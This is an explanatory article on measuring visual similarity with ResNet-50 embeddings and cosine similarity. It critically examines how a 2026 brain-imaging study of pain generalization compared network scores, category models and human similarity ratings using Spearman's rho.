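# Why a ResNet-50 image embedding predicts human similarity judgements poorly across words, pictures and cartoons

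## What does it mean to measure similarity with a network's embedding?

The written word "dog", a photograph of a dog and a cartoon of a dog look very different, but people still treat all three as the same thing. Psychologists and neuroscientists who study this ability have to distinguish how alike the items look from how alike people judge them to be. They measure judged similarity with people's ratings. To measure visual similarity, many researchers now use an artificial neural network. They feed each picture to the network, take the list of numbers it computes (the picture's embedding), and calculate how closely two lists match.

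A 2026 brain-imaging study of pain learning used the network ResNet-50 to measure similarity between words, photographs and drawings of animals and vehicles. This measure predicted people's similarity ratings only weakly (a rank correlation of .21). A model that contained only each item's category, animal or vehicle, predicted the same ratings well (.83).

### From a picture to an embedding

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. A convolutional neural network is a program that passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous ones. Most of the computation is convolution, in which the program slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products.

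A filter with two weights, −1 and +1, fits in three positions along a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9, 9, and the weighted sums are 0, 9 and 0. The output is large where dark meets light and zero where brightness stays the same, so this filter detects one kind of edge. A real filter covers a small square, and its outputs form a grid called a feature map. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, and some layers shrink the map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small block. The next layer slides its own filters over the result, so each number in a later layer depends on a wider patch of the original picture and on combinations of simpler patterns within that patch.

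Filters also save a lot of arithmetic. A unit connected to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 × 5 filter needs only 25. The network uses the same 25 weights across the whole image, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears.

Training sets these weights, starting from random values and using a large collection of labelled pictures. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the network's answers, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times. ResNet-50 learned this way to sort photographs by the object they show.

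An embedding is the list of numbers a network computes for a picture at a chosen layer. It represents the picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The similarity between two pictures depends on which layer is used, so a description of it is incomplete without the layer. *Task-relevant representational spaces in human memory traces* used AlexNet, an older convolutional network with eight layers, and obtained a separate table of similarities from each layer for the same set of images. The early tables reflected simple visual information and the last ones higher-order visual information.

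An image network like ResNet-50 receives a written word as pixels, just as it does a photograph, and has no dictionary in which to look up the word. Language researchers use a different kind of model to compute word embeddings, based on which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. These embeddings place "dog" near "puppy" regardless of the shapes of the letters.

### Cosine similarity

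Two embeddings are two lists of equal length, and there are several ways to score how well they match. The pain study used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows from the origin. For lists A = (a₁, a₂, …) and B = (b₁, b₂, …) the formula is

cos(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|A| × |B|)

where |A|, the length of A, is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + …. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

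Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let A = (1, 2, 2), B = (2, 1, 2) and C = (3, 0, 0). Each vector has length 3. For A, this is the square root of 1 + 4 + 4.

- A and B: (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or about .89.
- B and C: (2×3 + 1×0 + 2×0) / (3 × 3) = 6/9, or about .67.
- A and C: (1×3 + 2×0 + 2×0) / (3 × 3) = 3/9, or about .33.

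So B is most similar to A, and C is more similar to B than to A. Doubling every entry of C, to (6, 0, 0), doesn't change these similarities, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the numbers, not their overall size.

If a layer replaces its negative values with zero, no cosine can fall below 0, and even two unrelated pictures may score well above 0. A cosine of .6 therefore means little on its own, but a researcher can use the scores to rank pairs by similarity. Plain cosine also applies the same rule to every dimension, so it can't take into account that people may care a great deal about a few dimensions and hardly at all about the rest.

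### Comparing people's ratings with a network's scores

Ratings of many pairs form a similarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair of items. A network's cosines for the same pairs form a second matrix of the same shape. A hypothesis can also be expressed as a matrix. The category model, for example, has a 1 for every pair within a category and a 0 for every other pair. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list other sources, including how often people confuse two objects and how quickly they tell them apart.

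The last step is to measure how well the two tables agree, usually with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values. Nili and colleagues recommend this because there is seldom good reason to expect a straight-line relation between a model's numbers and the measurements. A rating of 80 need not correspond to a cosine of .80, or to any particular cosine. The rank correlation measures how consistently the pairs that people rate higher also get higher cosines.

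The most common rank correlation is Spearman's rho. Here is an example with invented numbers for four pairs, each made up of an item and the same cartoon of a dog.

| Item beside the dog cartoon | Human rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 90 | 1 | .70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "dog" | 80 | 2 | .20 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Photograph of a horse | 70 | 3 | .65 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
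| Photograph of a car | 10 | 4 | .40 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n pairs and no ties, rho equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/60, or .40. A rho of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way.

Without the word, people and the network rank the three photographs in the same order, so rho rises from .40 to 1. In this made-up case, the written word accounts for all of the disagreement, but someone who saw only the .40 could not tell.

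The category model assigns 1 to the first three items and 0 to the car. The three tied items share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets the average, 2, and the car gets 4. The shortcut formula is not exact when there are ties, so we compute an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks, which is the general definition of Spearman's rho. The result is about .77. The category model does not distinguish dogs from horses, yet it scores much higher than the network because it groups the word with the animals rather than the car, and that division matters most in these ratings. Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's tau-a to Spearman's rho when some of the competing models predict ties.

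The whole procedure is called representational similarity analysis. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it as a way to compare sources whose measurements cannot be matched one to one. A brain scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, a network produces values for thousands of artificial units, and a person gives a rating on a scale. Nobody knows which unit should correspond to which volume of tissue, and a rating has no units to match. But each source can produce a table of how similar the same items are, and these tables can be compared directly. The tables usually contain dissimilarities (such as 1 minus the cosine) instead of similarities. Switching both tables to dissimilarities reverses both rank orders, so rho stays the same.

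Two studies have used this method to compare images with language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's similarity judgements of images and of sentences had strikingly similar structures. Both sets of judgements also matched activity in much the same high-level visual areas of the brain while people viewed natural scenes. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used Spearman's rho to compare human similarity judgements with features from image networks and with embeddings of written captions. Some of the caption embeddings agreed with people better than any set of image features did, which suggests that people probably judge similarity by more than appearance, even when they see only pictures.

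### Generalization by looks and by meaning

The pain study needed to measure how alike things look because it was about generalization, the spread of a learned response to things that were not part of the learning. In perceptual generalization, the response spreads to things with similar sensory features. For example, someone who felt a shooting pain while bending over may come to fear other movements that feel similar. *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior* (Vandael, Vervliet and colleagues, 2023) discusses this pattern in connection with chronic pain. In conceptual generalization, the response spreads to things related in meaning. A person with a snake phobia may flinch at the word "snake", even though the word looks nothing like a snake.

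*Fear Generalization in Humans* (Dymond, Dunsmoor and colleagues, 2015) reviews laboratory versions of both. In a perceptual experiment by Lissek and colleagues (2008), a ring of one size often came with an electric shock and a ring of another size never did. The experimenters then showed eight rings of intermediate sizes, without shocks, and measured how strongly people blinked in response to a sudden stimulus. The blink reflex weakened gradually as the rings became less like the one paired with shocks. In a conceptual experiment by Dunsmoor and colleagues (2012), pictures of animals predicted a shock for some participants and pictures of tools predicted it for others. No picture appeared twice, so participants could not learn about a particular image. They still came to expect shocks from new members of the category paired with shocks, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating,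 rose too.

Both forms of similarity also affect how much pain people report. In *Generalization of learned pain modulation depends on explicit learning*, Koban, Kusko and Wager (2018) ran three studies with 134 participants across them. Participants learned to associate some cues with stronger heat and others with weaker heat, then saw new cues. They reported more pain after new cues that resembled the high-pain cue in appearance (the first two studies) or in concept (the third).

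Outside the laboratory, visual similarity and similarity of meaning are hard to separate, because things of one kind tend to look alike. A horse and a dog are both animals, and both have four legs, a coat and a long face. *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search* measured both kinds of similarity for 1,020 objects, with half of the object types animate and half inanimate. It used AlexNet for visual similarity and Word2Vec, a model that derives word embeddings from text, for similarity of meaning. From AlexNet's second layer onwards, pairs within a category scored higher on visual similarity than pairs across categories. Mean similarity of meaning was .173 within a category and .066 across categories, and the two measures were moderately correlated. So when a fear or pain response to one animal spreads to another, a sceptic can argue that the animals just looked alike.

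### Why researchers want an automatic measure

One answer to the sceptic is to ask people how alike the items look, but people who know that two pictures both show dogs may find it hard to ignore that knowledge. Scores derived indirectly from human judgements may have the same problem. *Combined conceptual and perceptual control of visual attention in search* measured perceptual similarity as distance in a 49-dimensional space that other researchers had derived from millions of human categorization judgements. Some of its dimensions are plainly visual, such as "red" and "round", but others, such as "hard" and "body-part related", are partly about meaning.

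A network's embedding can be used to score similarity without collecting new ratings. Anyone with the same images and software can reproduce the scores, and scoring thousands of pairs takes little computation. *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation* used this method for concepts as well as single pictures. For each concept, it averaged the embeddings of many images, then took cosines between the averages and compared them with cosines between word embeddings from a language model.

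Researchers also use networks to check their materials. *Hippocampal mechanisms underlying the resolution of competition in memory and perception* used 12 hand-picked pairs of very similar scenes, such as two barns or two lighthouses, and ran all 24 images through three networks, including ResNet-50. In every network, each matched pair scored higher for similarity than any mismatched pair. This is a fairly safe use of a network, because one that didn't represent the relevant features would be unlikely to reproduce the similarities the experimenters expected.

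The pain study based its conclusion on a weak correlation, which is harder to interpret than a strong one. It argued that if visual similarity predicts the ratings poorly and category predicts them well, people must have rated by category. This follows only if the network's score tracks visual resemblance as people see it across photographs, drawings and printed words. If ResNet-50 is bad at matching a cartoon dog to a photographed one, the correlation could be low even for people who rated by looks alone. ResNet-50 was also trained to classify photographs by the objects in them, so its embedding may already contain a good deal of category information, in which case it doesn't measure looks alone.

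## What did the pain study compare, and what did it find?

*Hippocampus mediates conceptual generalization of pain modulation* (Sutterlin-Guindon, Wager and Koban, 2026) tested whether people who learn that a cartoon animal predicts strong heat also feel more pain after seeing other animals, including animals shown only as a written word. The preprint came out in March 2026, and a new version with nearly the same abstract followed in October. The comparison with ResNet-50 takes up a few paragraphs of the methods, and its figures come from the March version. The researchers used it to check that participants grouped the cues by category, as the design assumed.

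### Learning that a cartoon predicts pain

The authors analysed data from 36 of 38 healthy volunteers, excluding two for head movement or technical problems. The learning phase used six cartoons, three of animals and three of vehicles, but each participant saw only one animal and one vehicle. Heat of 49 or 50 °C followed one cartoon (the high-pain cue), and heat of 48 or 49 °C followed the other (the low-pain cue). The authors varied which cartoons each participant saw and whether the animal or the vehicle preceded the stronger heat, so no particular picture could account for the results.

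Half of the trials with each cue used 49 °C. The heat on those trials was the same after either cartoon cue, so a consistent difference in reported pain has to come from the cue. On each of the 96 trials, participants rated how much pain they expected on a scale from 0 to 100, received the heat, and then rated how much pain they felt. Explicit learning was scored from the expectation ratings as how much more pain a person expected after the high-pain cue than after the low-pain cue on the 49 °C trials.

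The pain study cites Koban, Jepma and colleagues (2019), *Different brain networks mediate the effects of social and conditioned expectations*, for details of this phase. That paper reports the same numbers of volunteers and trials and the same temperatures, and it appears to describe the same session. It adds that, along with the cartoon, participants saw ten marks on a scale that supposedly showed how earlier participants had rated the pain. The experimenters had made up the marks, which were unrelated to the heat.

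People relied on the marks much more than on the cartoons. High rather than low marks had an effect of 11.75 points on expected pain and 4.78 points on felt pain, compared with 1.45 and 0.74 points for the cartoons. If high was coded as 1 and low as −1 here, as in the brain analysis, the gap between the two cartoons is twice as large, or about 1.5 points of felt pain out of 100. The effect of the cartoons was statistically reliable (the 95% interval for felt pain ran from 0.28 to 1.20) and grew over the session, as it would if people were learning. But it was small, and a response that spreads to new cues is usually weaker than the original, so the effect in the generalization phase was likely to be even smaller.

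### Eighteen new cues

The generalization cues were a cow, a horse, a dog, a car, a train and a truck, each shown as a drawing, a photograph and a written word, for a total of 18 cues, nine per category. Participants had seen none of them during learning. On each trial, a cue appeared for three seconds. After a pause of two to four seconds, a device on the participant's right leg delivered heat of 49 °C, and the participant rated the pain on the same scale as before. Each cue appeared in four trials on average, for a total of 72 trials across four scanning runs.

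The temperature never changed in this phase, so if people reported more pain after animals than after vehicles, they must have carried something over from the learning phase. The researchers did not ask people how much pain they expected this time, because they thought the question might bias the pain reports. As a result, they have no direct record of whether someone who had learned to fear the cartoon dog also expected more pain on reading "horse".

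Sutterlin-Guindon and colleagues write that category was the only feature the new cues shared with the conditioned cues. This is true of the written words, but a drawn cow and a cartoon dog also share four legs, a tail and a roughly similar outline, and a drawn truck and a cartoon car both have wheels and windows. Some new cues also represented the same object as a conditioned cue. The exemplar model, which predicts high similarity between a dog cartoon and a dog photograph, only makes sense if there was such an overlap. Anyone who learned with the dog cartoon would then have seen a drawn dog, a photographed dog and the word "dog" among the nine animal cues.

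### How people rated similarity

At the end of the experiment, participants rated how similar each of the 18 generalization cues was to each of the six cartoons, 108 pairs in all. The scale ran from "not similar at all" to "completely similar". They also rated the four cartoons they had not seen during learning. Participants never compared the generalization cues with each other, so every pair included a cartoon. In a third of the pairs, the other item was a written word.

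The instructions mentioned neither appearance nor meaning, to avoid pushing people towards either. Each participant had to decide what "similar" meant, and the pairs with words probably influenced that decision. The word "cow" looks no more like a cartoon dog than like a cartoon truck, so a participant trying to answer sensibly has little to go on except meaning. They may well then judge the photographs and drawings by meaning too, for consistency.

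The timing of the rating task could have had a similar effect. Participants did it after 96 trials in which the difference between one animal and one vehicle predicted the heat. Swapping the roles of animals and vehicles between participants doesn't remove this influence, because the distinction was useful to all of them. People who hadn't done those trials might have given appearance more weight.

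Because of a technical error, eleven participants rated only half of the pairs. The study combined everyone's answers into a single similarity matrix, using the median rating for each pair instead of the mean to limit the influence of the missing data. Each pair still has ratings from at least 25 people. But a group median mostly reflects the majority's ratings, so the matrix could look much the same whether a minority rated by appearance or nobody did.

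People rated dogs, horses and cows as very similar to the animal cartoons and dissimilar to the vehicle cartoons, whether they saw a word, a photograph or a drawing. This pattern was clear by eye.

### Three models of the ratings

The study then compared the matrix with three sets of predictions, using Spearman's rank correlation. The table shows what each model predicts when the other item in the pair is the cartoon of a dog.

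| Model | Photograph of a dog | The word "dog" | Drawing of a cow | Photograph of a truck | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .83 |
| Exemplar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | .63 |
| ResNet-50 | cosine | cosine | cosine | cosine | .21 |

The category and exemplar models both ignore format, and they differ only on pairs such as the cow and the dog, which are different animals in the same category. The ResNet-50 model measures similarity as the cosine between the embedding of the cartoon and the embedding of the new cue. The paper specifies the release of the network (Microsoft's, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face) but not the layer that the embeddings came from. It reports p < .0001 for all three correlations, although a correlation of .21 across 108 pairs would ordinarily give a p of about .03.

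They describe the ResNet-50 cosines as a measure based on "low-level image features", though that label is open to question for a network trained to recognise objects. They chose this network over others because its architecture had been shown to simulate early and middle stages of human visual processing. They cite Brain-Score for this, which ranks networks by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour.

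The researchers concluded from the three numbers that participants organised the cues by category rather than by perceptual similarity or by the particular object. They used this result to justify coding the cues by category in the analyses of pain and brain activity. If a participant's high-pain cue was an animal, all nine animal cues counted as 1 and all nine vehicle cues as −1, whatever their format.

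The correlation of .83 is the important one for this purpose, because the coding depends on people treating animals as belonging together across formats. The ratings show that they did, at least when asked. A network that also predicted the ratings well would not have made the coding wrong. ResNet-50's weak correlation matters only for the further claim that people were not judging by appearance.

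### Pain after the new cues

Across the whole group, the category of the new cue had no reliable effect on reported pain. But participants who had explicitly learned to expect more pain after their high-pain cartoon also reported more pain after new cues from the same category, although the heat stayed at 49 °C throughout. The paper's concluding section is worded more strongly: the new cues "increased pain ratings, especially in participants" with more explicit expectations. "Especially" suggests that ratings rose for everybody and rose more for some, but the group as a whole showed no reliable increase.

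This link with learning is a correlation across people. It fits the paper's explanation that a person forms a conscious expectation about a category and the expectation changes the pain. It would also fit a difference in how people use rating scales. Someone inclined to answer in line with the cue could do so when rating both expected and felt pain, even if the cue did not change the pain they felt.

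The pain study used mediation analysis to test whether activity in a brain region statistically accounts for the effect of category on pain ratings. This analysis estimates whether the region responds more strongly during heat that follows a high-category cue, and whether its activity tracks reported pain from trial to trial once category is taken into account, then tests the two links together. The left hippocampus, a region involved in memory, mediated the effect, more strongly in people with higher explicit-learning scores. Parts of the striatum, the thalamus and the default mode network (regions active in memory and thinking about meaning) also mediated it. The amygdala, which responds to threats, was more active after high-category cues but did not mediate the effect on pain.

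A brain region can mediate an effect that is absent on average because, as Koban and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper, this kind of analysis also picks up differences between people. If people whose hippocampus responds more to the category also show a closer link between that response and pain, the mediation can be significant even though the average effect on pain is near zero. This is a statistical relation, so showing that the hippocampus produces the extra pain would require changing its activity and checking whether the pain changes too.

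### Earlier experiments on categories and pain

*Generalisation of Placebo and Nocebo Effects* (Weng, Peerdeman and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on placebo and nocebo effects, in which an expectation makes symptoms better or worse. Its searches, last run in January 2024, found 13 experiments on whether these effects spread to new stimuli. Only three tested whether the effects spread within a conceptual category: the third study in Koban and colleagues' 2018 paper and two experiments in *Category-based generalization of placebo and nocebo effects* (Liu, Chen and Yu, 2019).

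The third study from 2018 closely resembled the later brain-imaging experiment. Its 36 participants learned over 80 trials to associate a drawing of an animal and a drawing of a vehicle with different levels of heat. They then saw 18 new animals and vehicles, as drawings, photographs and words, over 90 trials with medium heat. Weng and colleagues estimate that cues from the high-pain category increased pain by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.697, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fairly large one. The effect was stronger for the object that participants had learned about, such as a dog, than for other members of the category, such as a cow, and a model that codes only the category misses this difference.

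The 2026 study had the same number of participants and found no effect for the group as a whole. The two results don't really conflict, because if the true effect is 0.36 standard deviations, an experiment with 36 people will detect it only a little more than half the time. The invented ratings in the learning phase may have made detection even harder, because a participant who trusts ten other people's ratings has less reason to pay attention to the cartoon.

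The number of trials is a less convincing explanation. Weng and colleagues suggest that the first study in the 2018 paper found no group-level effect because it had too few learning trials and too many test trials. But their table shows that the third study, which did find an effect, had the same number of learning trials (80) and more test trials (90 against 55). The 2026 study had more learning trials and fewer test trials than the third study, but found no effect.

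In all three 2018 studies, people who had learned the link between cue and pain more explicitly also generalized more, and Koban and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. An earlier account, *Learning Effects on Pain Generalize to Perceptually and Conceptually Similar Cues*, made the stronger claim that explicit awareness was necessary for the effect. Its conceptual study appears to be the same experiment as the third 2018 study, which also had 36 participants, so it adds little independent support. The 2026 result adds some independent support because it comes from a later experiment with a similar design.

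Liu and colleagues used electric shocks instead of heat, and pictures of animals, tools and fruit. In their first experiment, participants saw eight pictures from a category paired with weak shocks and eight from a category paired with strong shocks, with fruit as the medium-pain control. Liu and colleagues rotated the categories through these roles. In the second experiment, participants learned from only one picture per category. Both experiments then tested participants on 16 new pictures paired with medium shocks. Weng and colleagues list 56 and 42 participants, while Liu and colleagues give a total of 104.

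According to Liu and colleagues, people reported more pain after new pictures that were conceptually similar to the high-pain pictures and less after those similar to the low-pain pictures. Weng and colleagues agree about the first experiment. For the second, they accept that pain relief generalized but say that increased pain did not, because ratings after the new pictures differed from ratings after the trained one. That test seems too strict, because if a new picture raised pain by half as much as the trained picture, the ratings would differ even though the effect had spread. Comparing the new high-pain pictures with the control category would test whether increased pain generalized at all.

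The effect sizes in the review have the same problem. The effect size for increased pain in the second experiment is −0.232 (interval −0.538 to 0.075). It measures the difference between new and trained pictures, so a value near zero would mean that the effect transferred almost completely. It can't be compared with the 0.36 from the 2018 study, which measures the difference between two categories of new cues.

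All of the cues in these two experiments were pictures, so no reanalysis could answer the objection that animals just look alike. The experiments with written words are better suited to answering it.

### ResNet-50 and the pain ratings

The 2026 study compared ResNet-50's cosine similarities with the similarity ratings but not with the pain ratings. Its model of pain included the cue's category and the participant's explicit-learning score, but no term for visual similarity. So the correlation of .21 does not show that visual similarity fails to explain how pain spreads from one cue to another.

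Even with a perfect measure of appearance, that conclusion would follow only if pain depended on the kind of similarity that people report when asked, and it may not. Someone with time to think may judge a cow and a dog similar because both are animals, yet react more strongly, a few seconds before a burst of heat, to a drawing that happens to look like the high-pain cartoon. Sutterlin-Guindon and colleagues allow for something like this by proposing two parallel mechanisms, one based on category expectations and one in regions such as the amygdala and insula, whose responses to generalized threat may stay unconscious.

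The first two studies of 2018 give independent reason to take appearance seriously. They used striped patches that differed only in the angle of the stripes, so the similarity between them was purely visual. Weng and colleagues calculate effects of 0.188 and 0.293 standard deviations for these studies. Only the second is clearly above zero, and both intervals overlap widely with that of the conceptual study, so we can't conclude from these figures that meaning changes pain more than appearance does.

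A direct test would need no new participants. For each trial, one could calculate how much closer the new cue's embedding is to that person's high-pain cartoon than to their low-pain cartoon, and add this visual score to the model of pain alongside category. If category still predicted pain in people who had learned the cues, and the visual score added nothing, the study's interpretation would be stronger.

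The written words can test the role of visual resemblance without using a network. The word "horse" doesn't look like a cartoon animal, so if people report more pain after animal words than after vehicle words, resemblance to the cartoon can't be the reason. Each participant had about 24 trials with words, which may be too few to find a difference given how small the effect of the original cartoons was.

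## How much do the three correlations show?

The pain study's three correlations (.83 for the category model, .63 for the exemplar model and .21 for ResNet-50) aren't directly comparable, because the models make different kinds of predictions. The category and exemplar models predict only yes or no, so neither can reach 1 unless people's ratings also take just two values. ResNet-50's cosines can differ for every pair, so it could in principle reach 1, but it also has many more chances to get the order wrong.

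Sutterlin-Guindon and colleagues don't report how high each model could have scored. We calculated the ceilings and worked cases below from the study's design and its three published correlations.

### The highest score for a yes-or-no model

Suppose no two of the 108 pairs have the same rating, so their ranks run from 1 (least similar) to 108 (most similar). A yes-or-no model does best when its "yes" pairs fill the top ranks. Their mean rank is then 54 higher than that of the "no" pairs, however many "yes" pairs there are.

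To turn this gap into a correlation, multiply it by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of "yes" pairs, and divide by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is very nearly 108/√12, or 31.2. The number of pairs cancels out, leaving

highest rho ≈ √(3p(1 − p))

In the category model, half of the pairs are "yes" pairs, so the ceiling is .866. In the exemplar model, if each of the six cartoons shows one of the six objects used as cues, 18 of the 108 pairs are "yes" pairs, so p is 1/6 and the ceiling is .645. All six cartoons probably do show a cue object, because if only five did, the ceiling would be about .60, below the .63 that the study reports.

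Both models therefore came close to their maximum possible scores, .83 out of .866 and .63 out of .645. The exemplar model scored lower mostly because it has fewer "yes" pairs.

Ties in the ratings would change these ceilings. For example, many people may have given every animal–vehicle pair the lowest rating. If all 54 of those pairs had the same median rating, the ceilings would rise to about .93 and .69, and both models would be slightly further below them.

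### Did people ignore which animal it was?

The paper concludes that people did not rate only by object, and the correlations support this. If they had, the category model would have scored about .29, and only because every same-object pair is also a same-category pair. The paper does not conclude that people cared about the category and not about the particular object, though the gap between .83 and .63 could easily be read that way.

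We can test the stronger reading using the same overlap between the two models, which correlate at .45. If the particular object made no difference once the category was known, the exemplar model should score about .83 × .45, or .37. It scored .63, so people rated the dog cartoon as more similar to a dog cue than to a cow cue. Ties in the ratings don't affect this calculation.

A model with three levels (same object, same category but different object, different category) has a ceiling of .913. Its actual score can be calculated from the published correlations, because its ranks are a weighted sum of the two yes-or-no models. That score is about .88, higher than the category model's .83.

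None of this explains why people rated same-object pairs higher. A photographed dog and a cartoon dog are the same kind of animal, but the photographed dog also looks more like the cartoon dog than a photographed cow does. The written words could separate meaning from looks here too, if people also gave the word "dog" a higher rating than the word "cow" when each was paired with the dog cartoon.

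### How format can hide category

ResNet-50's correlation is only .21, although its ceiling is 1. The study calculated a single correlation across drawings, photographs and words, so a large difference between formats can make the result low even if the embedding distinguishes the categories perfectly. The low correlation therefore may not mean that the embedding contains little of what people used to judge similarity.

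Take a made-up network whose cosine to the cartoons is always highest for drawings, lower for photographs and lowest for words. Within each format, it separates the categories without a single error. Its cosines would then have these ranks, where 108 is the most similar:

| Format of the cue | Same category as the cartoon | Different category |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 91–108 | 73–90 |
| Photograph | 55–72 | 37–54 |
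| Written word | 19–36 | 1–18 |

If people rated every same-category pair above every different-category pair, with no consistent order otherwise, the network's rho with their ratings would be about .75 for the drawings, the photographs and the words separately, but only about .25 for all 108 pairs pooled. In the network's pooled ranking, same-category pairs have a mean rank of 63.5 and different-category pairs 45.5, a gap of 18, whereas perfect separation would give a gap of 54.

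The written words might well contribute nothing, since the letters of "horse" look no more like an animal than those of "truck" do. If the network ranks the word pairs at random and everything else stays the same, the pooled rho is about .17. The reported .21 falls between these two values, so it is compatible with an embedding that distinguishes animals from vehicles perfectly in every drawing and photograph.

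The correlation of .21 is also compatible with an embedding that contains no category information. Suppose people rated by object and category as in the three-level model, but within each level rated drawings a little higher than photographs, and photographs higher than words. A network whose cosines reflected only format would then reach a rho of about .35, so a weaker tendency of this kind in the ratings could produce .21 on its own.

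The pooled correlation doesn't distinguish these two networks, even though they are about as different as they could be. A separate correlation for each format, which the study doesn't report, would distinguish them because format would be constant. Each would rest on only 36 pairs (six cues and six cartoons), but a value near .75 for drawings would still look very different from one near zero. Later evidence on drawings and cartoons bears on how strongly format affects the embeddings of real networks.

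If format dominates the cosines, the weak correlation is mainly evidence about drawing style and does not test whether people judged by shape. Format is part of how things look, and a drawn truck may look more like a cartoon dog than a photographed dog does because of its outlines and flat colours. People who ignored this were not rating by overall appearance, which supports part of the study's conclusion. But they could ignore drawing style and still judge by shape, such as four legs and a tail against wheels and windows.

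### Why Spearman's rho can favour simple models

The choice of statistic also favours the category model, because Spearman's rho penalises random ordering but not ties. A second model that made the same split between categories but put the pairs within each category in random order would get every distinction right that the category model does. Yet with untied ratings perfectly ordered by category, the category model scores .866 and the second model averages .75.

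This can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Nili and colleagues showed this with brain data they had simulated for 92 images and 12 subjects, so they knew the true similarity structure. The true model significantly outperformed every other candidate when they used Kendall's tau-a, but two category models significantly outperformed it when they used Spearman's rho on the same data.

Kendall's tau-a compares every pair of entries in the similarity matrix. It is the number of pairs the model orders the same way as the data, minus the number it orders the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. With 108 entries there are 5,778 pairs, and the category model predicts the order of 2,916 of them. If all of those predictions are right, tau-a is .50. The second model also averages .50, because its right and wrong guesses cancel out.

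Other researchers have followed this advice in similar comparisons. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) used tau-a to compare category models and vision models with brain recordings. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017) used it with human similarity judgements, so its method closely resembles that of the pain study.

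Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, and Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, proposed a faster alternative that they call rho-a. It is the average Spearman's rho one would get by breaking all ties at random, over and over. Nobody has to do the random draws, because there is a direct formula:

rho-a = 12 × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (n³ − n) − 3(n + 1) / (n − 1)

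Here n is the number of entries, and x and y are their ranks in the two matrices, with each tied entry given the average of the tied ranks. The category model and the model with random guesses have the same rho-a on average, .75.

If the pain ratings have no ties, we can convert the published correlations to rho-a by multiplying each one by its model's ceiling. We calculated the three-level model's .88 above.

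| Model | Spearman's rho | Highest possible rho | rho-a | Highest possible rho-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | .83 | .87 | .72 | .75 |
| Exemplar | .63 | .65 | .41 | .42 |
| Three levels | .88 | .91 | .80 | .83 |
| ResNet-50 | .21 | 1 | .21 | 1 |

The category model's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from .62 to .51, which is still very large. So the treatment of ties is a flaw in the comparison, but fixing it would not change the order of the models. Mixing formats is a more serious problem for interpreting the .21.

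### Two p-values for one correlation

The paper gives two p-values for the ResNet-50 correlation, one below .0001 in the methods and one of .01 in a figure caption. Neither matches the .03 from an ordinary two-sided test that treats the 108 pairs as independent. The test statistic is .21 × √(106 / (1 − .21²)), or about 2.2. A one-sided test would give about .015, which is close to the caption's value. For a two-sided p below .0001, rho would have to be about .37 or more. The methods section may repeat the p-value for the other two correlations, or the study may have used a different test.

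The study's argument depends on the relation between the network and the ratings being weak. A confidence interval is more useful for judging this than the p-value, which tests only whether the relation differs from zero. Under the same assumption of independent pairs, the 95% interval for a correlation of .21 runs from roughly .02 to .38. The category model's correlation of .83 is far above that range.

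But the 108 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 24 items. Each cartoon appears in 18 pairs and each generalization cue in six. If the artist drew one cartoon in an unusual style, all 18 of its cosines may be low. The study therefore has less information than 108 independent pairs would provide, and the true interval is probably wider.

Researchers often deal with this by shuffling whole items instead of single pairs. They randomly reassign the item labels in one matrix and recalculate the correlation, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* (2018) used 10,000 shuffles to test whether the visual similarity between objects was related to their conceptual similarity. The correlation was almost zero (a tau-a of .01) and not significant.

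The test needs enough items. Six items have only 720 possible orders, which Nili and colleagues consider too few, and their software requires at least 20 items by default. Shuffling only the pain study's six cartoons could never give a p-value below 1/720, or about .001. Shuffling the 18 cues is more promising because they have far more possible orders.

The meaning of the test also depends on which cues can be swapped. If a drawing can swap with a word, the test can detect anything the cosines and the ratings have in common, including a shared effect of format. If drawings swap only with drawings, photographs with photographs and words with words, format stays fixed in every shuffle, so a correlation well above the shuffled ones would mean that the embedding contains something about the objects themselves that people also used. The two made-up networks, one with perfect category information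 and one with none, would give opposite results on this restricted test.

### Would other animals and vehicles give the same result?

The shuffling test checks whether two matrices are related for these particular items. The study's conclusion is about categories and visual similarity in general, but its three animals are all four-legged mammals. A goldfish or a snake would look much less like the cartoons, and people might rate it differently.

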